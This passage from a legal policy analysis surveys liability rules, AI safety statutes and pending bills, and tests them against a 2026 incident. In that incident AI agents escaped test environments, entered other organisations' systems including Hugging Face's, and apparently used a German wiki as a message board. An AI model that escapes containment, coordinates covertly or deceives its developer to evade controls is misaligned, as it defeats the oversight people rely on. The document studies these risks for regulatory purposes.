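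Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. A developer could, for instance, train its agents to stop making small, visible escapes but leave unchanged whatever made them try. Weil acknowledges this danger, and would allow the damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but it gives the jury another technical question to answer.

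### A fee paid to the government

Trout prefers to charge developers in advance. The government would promise to cover disasters that no private insurer could, and developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and the estimated risk. For example, if a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the fee would be $10 billion. The developer in this example could not afford to train the model until it had made the model safer. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent would reduce the fee to $1 billion.

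The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. It rewards those whose answers are more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10 per cent of the group to say "one in 100" and 25 per cent do, those who said it earn a bonus. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout proposes outnumbering them with independent experts, fining anyone who colludes, and perhaps ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

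The method rewards people for reporting what they believe but cannot make their beliefs accurate, so experts who all overlooked the same thing would still earn their bonuses. Trout also concedes that a government cannot compensate anyone for human extinction. For that risk, the fee would serve only as a tax, and he would spend part of the money on safety research. Public money would top up projects according to how many developers supported them. Under the usual version of the formula he borrows, four developers giving $1 million each would bring a project's total to $16 million, while a single gift of $4 million would attract no public money.

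The remedies have very different effects on the $10 billion developer:

| Rule | Developer's expected cost | Share of the $10 billion expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims can prove it half the time | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Strict liability | $100 million | 1% |
| Strict liability with $50 billion of insurance | $600 million | 6% |
| Strict liability with near-miss damages, at a 10% chance of a near miss | $1.1 billion | 11% |
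| Fully insured liability capped at $200 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| Government fee | $10 billion | 100% |

The figures assume that insurers and officials know the risk is 1 per cent, and leave out insurers' costs and profits.

### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The legal experts Eastland consulted doubt that existing law is strong enough for this approach (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

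The most developed bill is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous. For a defective condition, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". Someone claiming careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill does not specify whether the same test applies to a defective condition, and lawyers would contest that question first.

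Other parts of the bill would also help victims. Its definition of "design" includes unexpected skills or behaviours, so a developer could not argue that it never designed what the model did. Its definition of "harm" includes financial injury, which might let online shops recover the income they lost when an agent disabled their hosting company. Developers could not use contracts to waive these rights.

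The bill would also change the hospital case, where the security company that ran the agent is the more likely defendant in a negligence claim. If the company had used the model as the developer intended, the court would dismiss the company from the federal claim as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the security company would be liable in its place. That helps victims when the developer is a start-up that has gone bankrupt, but few deployers could pay for a catastrophe, and the bill does not require insurance.

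Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argues that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools and fall behind foreign competitors. Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings treat chatbots as the cause of teenagers' deaths before any court had ruled that they were. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says could raise due process problems. Like the GUARD Act, the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

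On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. That is stricter than the Hawley–Murphy hacking bill, which would protect developers that had reasonable safeguards. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI companies' liability for the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

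### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive to replace its 1985 rules. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, and the directive sets no cap. In England and the United States, whether software counts as a product remains an open question.

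Its rules on evidence may matter more. If the hospital were in France, the patient's family would have to present enough facts to make its claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. If the developer complied but the system's complexity still made the case excessively difficult for the family to prove, the court could presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the family showed that what the court presumed was likely. The developer could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

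The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial loss or for damage to property or data used only for work. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore get nothing. A developer has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which would protect it when an unreleased model escapes from a test. In most EU countries, it can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. For new kinds of AI behaviour, that defence could bring back much of the argument about foreseeability that strict liability is supposed to remove.

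In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have given claimants in negligence cases similar help with evidence. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Tran reads both directives as recognition of how hard it is for people to prove that an AI system harmed them. Businesses and people with purely financial losses still depend on each country's negligence law.

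### Immunity in return for disclosure or certification

Some legislators want to protect developers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would give developers immunity for errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses their product at work, provided they publish information about how the model works and where it fails. The bill would still allow claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The reasoning is that a doctor who knows the patient and the tool's limits is best placed to catch a mistake. This is persuasive for a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis, but less so for a system whose reasoning the doctor cannot check.

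Illinois Senate Bill 3444 went much further. It would have exempted the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill does not appear to have become law. Illinois instead enacted Senate Bill 315, which requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it on 6 July (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

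There is a reasonable argument for giving developers immunity in exchange for meeting safety conditions. The threat of liability gives the $10 billion developer reason to spend only $100 million on precautions. If immunity persuaded it to accept inspections that led it to spend $500 million, the public would be safer. But that depends on the conditions, and under SB 3444 the developer could have met the main one by publishing reports, even if its precautions were poor. Certification by independent experts would be a better condition, although certifiers that compete for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient. A Californian bill, SB 813, would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection in injury suits, but it stalled in 2025.

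SB 3444 also offered victims nothing in return. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market for childhood vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 by protecting the remaining manufacturers from most suits, but it also set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without proof of fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) treats quick relief for victims as a separate approach from deterrence. An immunity law with a fund could provide that relief even if it deterred nobody.

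A law can also create immunity without calling it that. The Fulcrum describes a proposed federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, which would defeat many of the chatbot suits. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from regulating AI. A paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website warned that this would block wrongful-death suits, because the Supreme Court counts product liability claims as a form of regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

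### Open models and foreign victims

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor users, withdraw the model or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. Making it pay for any harm others cause with the model might end open publication, which benefits researchers and small companies. But existing law may excuse developers too easily. LawAI points out that a criminal's misuse or alteration of a model may break the chain of causation. The AI LEAD Act would likewise excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, and the EU directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

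Developers cannot control an open model after they publish its weights, which makes the decision to publish more important. If a developer's tests show that a model can break into hospital computer systems once users remove its safeguards, the developer can foresee that some users will use it for such attacks. Strict liability limited to catastrophic harm would leave most open models unaffected, because few could contribute to a catastrophe. For those few, insurers would probably charge so much that developers would keep the weights private.

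Victims have a harder time when the developer is in another country. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the question of which country's courts and laws would apply. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. This makes it easier to sue but does not bring the developer's assets into the country. The EU directive is more effective because it also lets victims claim against the company that imported the product.

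Neither law helps people in a country with weak courts and almost no insurance market. An international fund could pay them directly, and Tran cites nuclear and vaccine compensation as models. Persuading governments to contribute would be difficult. Tran doubts that rival states would agree on a fund while they are racing to build AI, and asks why taxpayers should cover private companies' risks. A levy on developers would spare taxpayers, but each government would have to impose it on its own companies for the benefit of foreigners.

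## Rules that apply before harm: reporting, testing and orders to stop a model

Courts award damages only after harm has occurred, and damages deter only companies that expect to pay them. Several legislatures have therefore given AI developers duties that apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. The European Union and California have such rules in force for the most capable models, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. Members of Congress have written many proposals, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

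### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. Risk from information that people can easily find elsewhere doesn't count.

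The crimes are conduct that "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human engaged in it. Unlike the Florida attorney general's remark about charging ChatGPT, the clause is not an accusation of murder and only helps define which risks a developer must assess. But it raises the same difficulty with the mental element, because a court would have to decide what state of mind to attribute to the hypothetical human. Cyberattacks don't raise this problem, since they count without any comparison to a human crime. The threshold of 50 casualties also applies to the murder clause, so the risk that an agent acting on its own will kill one person does not count as a catastrophic risk.

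A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. But nobody has to approve the framework, and the law sets no minimum standard of safety. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

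Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. There are four kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury;
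- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The protection for whistleblowers may matter more, because outsiders would otherwise struggle to discover that a company had ignored its own framework. An employer may not punish employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the law.

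The AI Safety Newsletter calls SB 53 a weaker sequel to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, including the murder clause.

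The reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. It runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a developer that had the facts would gain little by delaying an official conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

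A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file owes only $1,000 a day. Neither state requires the annual independent audits that Illinois adopted in July.

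### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for model developers on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market, arising from a model's reach or from its foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and sets no threshold for deaths or damage.

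The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. It is voluntary, but following it helps a developer show that it complies with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

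The Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate its model, and require the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

### Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of these powers concerns the agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,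 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the act covers these incidents. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment.

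The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", which the act describes as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation. Both companies meant to stay inside one, which weakens the argument the Commission could make that a test became real-world testing when the agents entered other people's computers. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's two models. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI released it in July after a limited preview of about two weeks, so customers were getting access at around the time of the attack. A developer's duty to manage the risks of a model on the market arguably continues while it tests that model further. The exemption protects OpenAI much better for the second model, which it had not released.

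The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would surely object to a fine for anything it did before that date. A failure that continued into the autumn, such as an uncorrected, inadequate risk assessment, would be easier to punish. The Commission has also asked whether the agents hit any organisation based in the EU. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board may be one.

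### Proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Require safety frameworks and audits, and block some state laws for three years |
| Secure AI Development Act | Introduced in the Senate, 21 July | Set up testing before release and voluntary incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House, 23 July | Let the government order a developer to slow or stop a model |
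| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, 23 July | Require audits and transparency reports |
| Senate negotiators' bill | No published text by mid-September | Impose a duty of care and let the government block a release |
| Anthropic's bill | Private draft, leaked in October | Let the government block a model by going to court |
| House Democrats' plans | In preparation, November | Require testing, consumer safeguards and liability |

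The Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has the most detailed emergency provisions. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the secretary of homeland security would decide when to act, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The triggers include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million of economic damage, a loss of control, and a model that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown order.

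The secretary could order a company to slow a model, limit access to it or shut it down completely, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Companies would have to report certain incidents, preserve evidence such as model weights and activity records, and build the technical means to obey orders. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, which is 20 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Other violations of the bill could cost $2 million a day.

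In the Senate, the talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar started from a different idea, that developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty of care in negligence normally matters only after somebody has suffered harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that under this proposal the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions beforehand. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, thought this bill the most likely to lead to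 action in 2026, despite the concerns of Maria Cantwell, the commerce committee's senior Democrat.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by going to court and showing a judge an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the senators' plan, a model would presumably stay off the market while its developer sued, unless a judge ruled otherwise, whereas Anthropic's draft would let people keep using the model until the government won in court.

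Senator Mark Warner's milder Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before release, but reporting incidents would be voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, takes its audit and transparency report provisions from their longer Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

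Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Any that do not pass will lapse when this Congress ends, and the plans EconoTimes reported are for the next Congress.

### Preemption of state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is the most disputed part of the Great American AI Act. For three years, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Its thresholds are the same as California's, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day. A document from Trahan's office says that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state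 attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft federal AI bill's three-year preemption of state laws would turn the floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would require audits of the largest developers twice a year, but Tech Times reported that House Democrats also objected within hours (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

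The case for one national rule is that developers release the same model everywhere, so a second set of state paperwork adds cost without necessarily adding safety. Under the draft, states would lose little of what they have already enacted, and audits twice a year would be stricter than anything in SB 53. The larger loss would be the states' power to respond to new problems. New York set a 72-hour deadline within months of California's 15-day one, while Congress has yet to pass any deadline. A shorter freeze, or one limited to matters the federal law covers, would address much of Carson's objection. Ordinary negligence suits would probably survive in any case, because negligence law does not specifically regulate AI development.

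### The Hugging Face attack under each set of rules

The laws and bills set very different thresholds:

| | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act and Code | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death is reportable | At least 10 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | "Serious harm", with no figure | At least $100 million |
| Cyberattack | If it runs without human oversight and could cause either total | A serious breach is reportable | Covered if it reaches another trigger |
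| Weapons | Expert-level help that could cause either total | Signatories must assess the risk | Covered if it reaches another trigger |
| Loss of control | If it could cause either total, though any injury is reportable | Signatories must assess the risk | Enough by itself |

OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack by its agents in July. The attack killed and injured nobody, which rules out two of the law's four kinds of incident, and it caused far less than $1 billion of damage, which rules out a third. The fourth is deception of the developer. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, which might not apply because this test was meant to provoke hacking. But an agent can break out of a test without deceiving anyone, and California would also have to show that the escape revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

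OpenAI may still have broken the law in another way. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. If OpenAI promised secure isolation or constant monitoring in its framework and failed to provide it, each failure could cost the company up to $1 million.

OpenAI knew of its role by 21 July at the latest, when it announced it. Counting from that day gives these deadlines:

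| Rules | Was the attack reportable? | To whom, and by when | What could the authority order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services, 5 August | Nothing |
| RAISE, if it had been in force | Probably not | New York's new office, 24 July | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, unless the research exemption applies | AI Office, 26 July | Fixes, or limits on the EU market |
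| Kill Switch Act, if it had been in force | Probably, as a loss of control | Department of Homeland Security; published summaries give no deadline | Slowing, suspension or shutdown |

The European powers are poorly suited to this case, though they are strong as written. The Commission could not enforce the act in July, and taking a model off the European market does not stop a company from testing it in California. The Kill Switch Act would apply to a test, but even a shutdown order on 21 July would have come too late to help Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion itself.

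An earlier order could have helped. If California is right that there were warning signs for weeks, a duty to report each escape, however harmless, might have led a regulator to pause the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face. The threshold for reporting would have to be far lower than any of the American ones for deaths or damage, which would produce many trivial reports. The duty would also work only if the company noticed the escapes.

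### Disclosure, licensing or emergency orders

Disclosure is the least intrusive approach, and the only one that American states have made law for frontier models. It makes developers' promises enforceable and leaves a record for later lawsuits. Critics rightly say it demands little, since a developer largely writes its own rules and risks only a small fine for breaking them. A $1 million fine is about a ten-thousandth of one per cent of the value of a company worth $850 billion. Like a duty to report dangerous chatbot users, disclosure also rewards companies that do not look for dangers they would have to report.

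Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants the government to require independent reviewers inside AI companies, which would address that weakness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American reactors since the late 1970s. Inspectors can miss serious problems, as they did with the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid, but they make it harder for a company to avoid learning about them.

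Licensing would require a developer to prove that a model is safe enough before releasing it. The bill that comes closest is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), it would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that include federal approval of AI products before release.

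The Trump administration argues that heavy restrictions would hurt American competitiveness. More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, warned in July that restricting models with published weights would concentrate power in a few developers. A licensing agency would also need expert staff, and the director of the government's AI testing centre left in July after three months in the job. A licence for release would have come too late to prevent the July attack, because one of the two models involved was unreleased. Licensing would have to cover training or internal testing, and would then regulate much more of a company's research.

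The United States already has something like informal licensing of AI models. OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the administration's request, even though a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The Commerce Department had earlier used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, and lifted them around the end of June. This system is fast, but developers have no published standard to meet, and the public has little way of knowing whether officials held back the right models. A statute with clear triggers and a right of appeal would be better even for developers who dislike regulation.

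Emergency powers impose no burden while models work safely, and they do not require officials to predict every danger in advance. But officials could misuse them or act in a panic. Shutting down a widely used model could interrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it, and foreign governments worry that the United States could switch off systems their countries use. Politico reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats in July to push back on talk of a "kill switch". The Kill Switch Act's graduated orders address part of this concern, because the government could suspend one dangerous use and leave the rest running, though no order can recall a model whose weights are already public.

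Of the three, emergency powers are the easiest to justify for models that developers still control, provided that a court can review an order quickly. But an agency will use these powers too late if it learns from the news that a model has escaped. It needs early reports, including reports about internal tests, and someone other than the developer to check them. Licensing every release would add protection mainly against dangers that testers can find beforehand, so the case for licensing is strong for models that may help people build weapons and weaker for other models.

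## Legal limits on regulating dangers not yet shown

An emergency order or a licence lets officials act against a model before it has hurt anyone, sometimes because of an ability that nobody has yet seen it use. The rule of law allows this under certain conditions. The rule officials apply must have clear terms, rest on authority from the legislature, and punish nobody for conduct that was lawful at the time. Officials must have evidence of the danger, keep the burden in proportion to it, treat similar companies alike, and give them a hearing and access to a court. American courts enforce these conditions strictly against criminal laws and government agencies, but much less strictly when Congress regulates business.

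### Clear terms

Under the American vagueness doctrine, a statute is void if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it gives officials no standard for enforcing it. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how someone ordinarily commits the crime and estimate the risk in that imagined case. The Court saw no problem with applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

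A law against running an agent that poses a substantial risk of entering strangers' computers would probably be clear enough, because it concerns a real agent on a real network. California's SB 53 comes closer to the problem in *Johnson* when it counts conduct that would be murder if a human did it, because a court has to imagine a human in the agent's place. The clause will probably survive because it carries only civil penalties. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop selling drug paraphernalia, the Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation and civil penalties, and that requiring knowledge or intent can make an unclear law fairer. The Hawley–Murphy hacking bill would be much more exposed to a vagueness challenge, because it reportedly imposes criminal liability for lacking "reasonable" safeguards.

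### Punishment after the fact

The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which make conduct a crime or increase its penalty after it has happened. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar ban. If Congress creates a new hacking offence for AI developers in 2027, prosecutors cannot use it to charge developers over break-ins that happened in 2026. Courts also may not punish past conduct by stretching an old statute without warning. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed the trespass convictions of two Black students who had held a sit-in at a drugstore restaurant, because South Carolina's court had given the trespass law a new and unforeseeable meaning.

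Since *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court has applied the ban on ex post facto laws only to criminal punishment, not to civil liability. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn* (1976), it let Congress make coal companies pay for lung disease that miners had contracted before the law existed. Congress must state clearly that a law applies to past conduct, as the proposed AI LEAD Act does. Claims for compensation under that bill would probably survive a constitutional challenge. Punitive damages for earlier conduct would be harder to defend, because their purpose is to punish.

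### Authority from the legislature

Congress may leave the details of a law to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle in only one year, 1935, and in 2025 it rejected the same challenge to a telephone subsidy.

The major questions doctrine has more force. When an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance, the Court requires clear authorization from Congress. In 2021 it blocked a national ban on evictions that the CDC had based on a 1944 law about the spread of disease. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it refused to let the EPA use a vague provision to push power companies away from coal. An agency that relied on a general power over commerce to order every large developer to stop training would probably lose for the same reason. The objection would largely disappear if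 Congress specified by statute who may halt training and when.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the rule that judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If a law covers "dangerous capabilities" without defining them, judges will decide what the phrase means. Legislators who want an agency's engineers to decide which capabilities are dangerous must expressly give the agency that job in the statute, which the decision allows. The court then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

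### The Benzene decision

Congress needs little evidence for an ordinary economic law. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that a legislative choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". An agency, by contrast, must justify its rules, and the leading case on how much it must show concerns the regulation of benzene.

Benzene, a common industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. It had ample evidence of harm well above 10 ppm but hardly any below. In one Dow Chemical study, three of 594 workers exposed to 2 to 9 ppm died of leukaemia, compared with an expected 0.2, but the researchers thought other chemicals might be responsible. To justify the lower limit, OSHA relied on a general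 policy of presuming that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proved otherwise, and of setting the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require $266 million of investment and reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice Stevens wrote in the plurality opinion that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people consider driving safe enough. Before setting a standard, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the standard would reduce it. The agency had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, and it had not tried to do so.

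Stevens denied that this would force OSHA to wait for deaths. The agency could decide what counted as significant and did not have to calculate an exact probability. It could err on the side of protection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions, and it could order medical tests at exposures below the limit to check whether the limit was low enough. Stevens considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour would be fatal.

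An industry witness had estimated that exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a risk to each worker of one in 90,000 a year, or one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half of Stevens's second figure. OSHA rejected the estimate and relied on its policy. It might have won if it had accepted the estimate and explained why such a risk was significant.

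The precedent is weaker than its reputation. Only three of the nine justices joined the passage on the burden of proof and imperfect science. Justice William Rehnquist voted against OSHA on the separate ground that Congress had given away its legislative power, and four justices dissented. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law journal comment, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing". The Court was also interpreting a single statute, so Congress could require less evidence from an AI regulator.

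OSHA made the missing calculation and adopted the same 1 ppm limit in 1987. The researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that the delay would cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths.

### The Pfizer judgment

European Union law includes the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have established that it exists. In December 1998 the EU's Council banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. One was virginiamycin, made only by Pfizer. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making a related human medicine useless. The evidence on whether this happened was incomplete, and the EU's own committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned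 the drug.

Pfizer sued, and in 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all its claims, according to the case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. The court held that authorities can act without "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real, but not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the judgment and a companion case, explains that authorities must first assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

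The Council could depart from its committee's conclusion only by giving reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court accepted that the Council had done so by drawing on evidence in the committee's report, the work of other expert bodies and an experiment on live rats. In a companion case brought by the drug company Alpharma, the court upheld the ban on a second antibiotic although the committee had not given an opinion on it.

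EU courts can also find that officials were not cautious enough. In 2007 the same court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes precaution as an "inner limit" on the institutions' discretion.

### Applying both tests to an AI catastrophe

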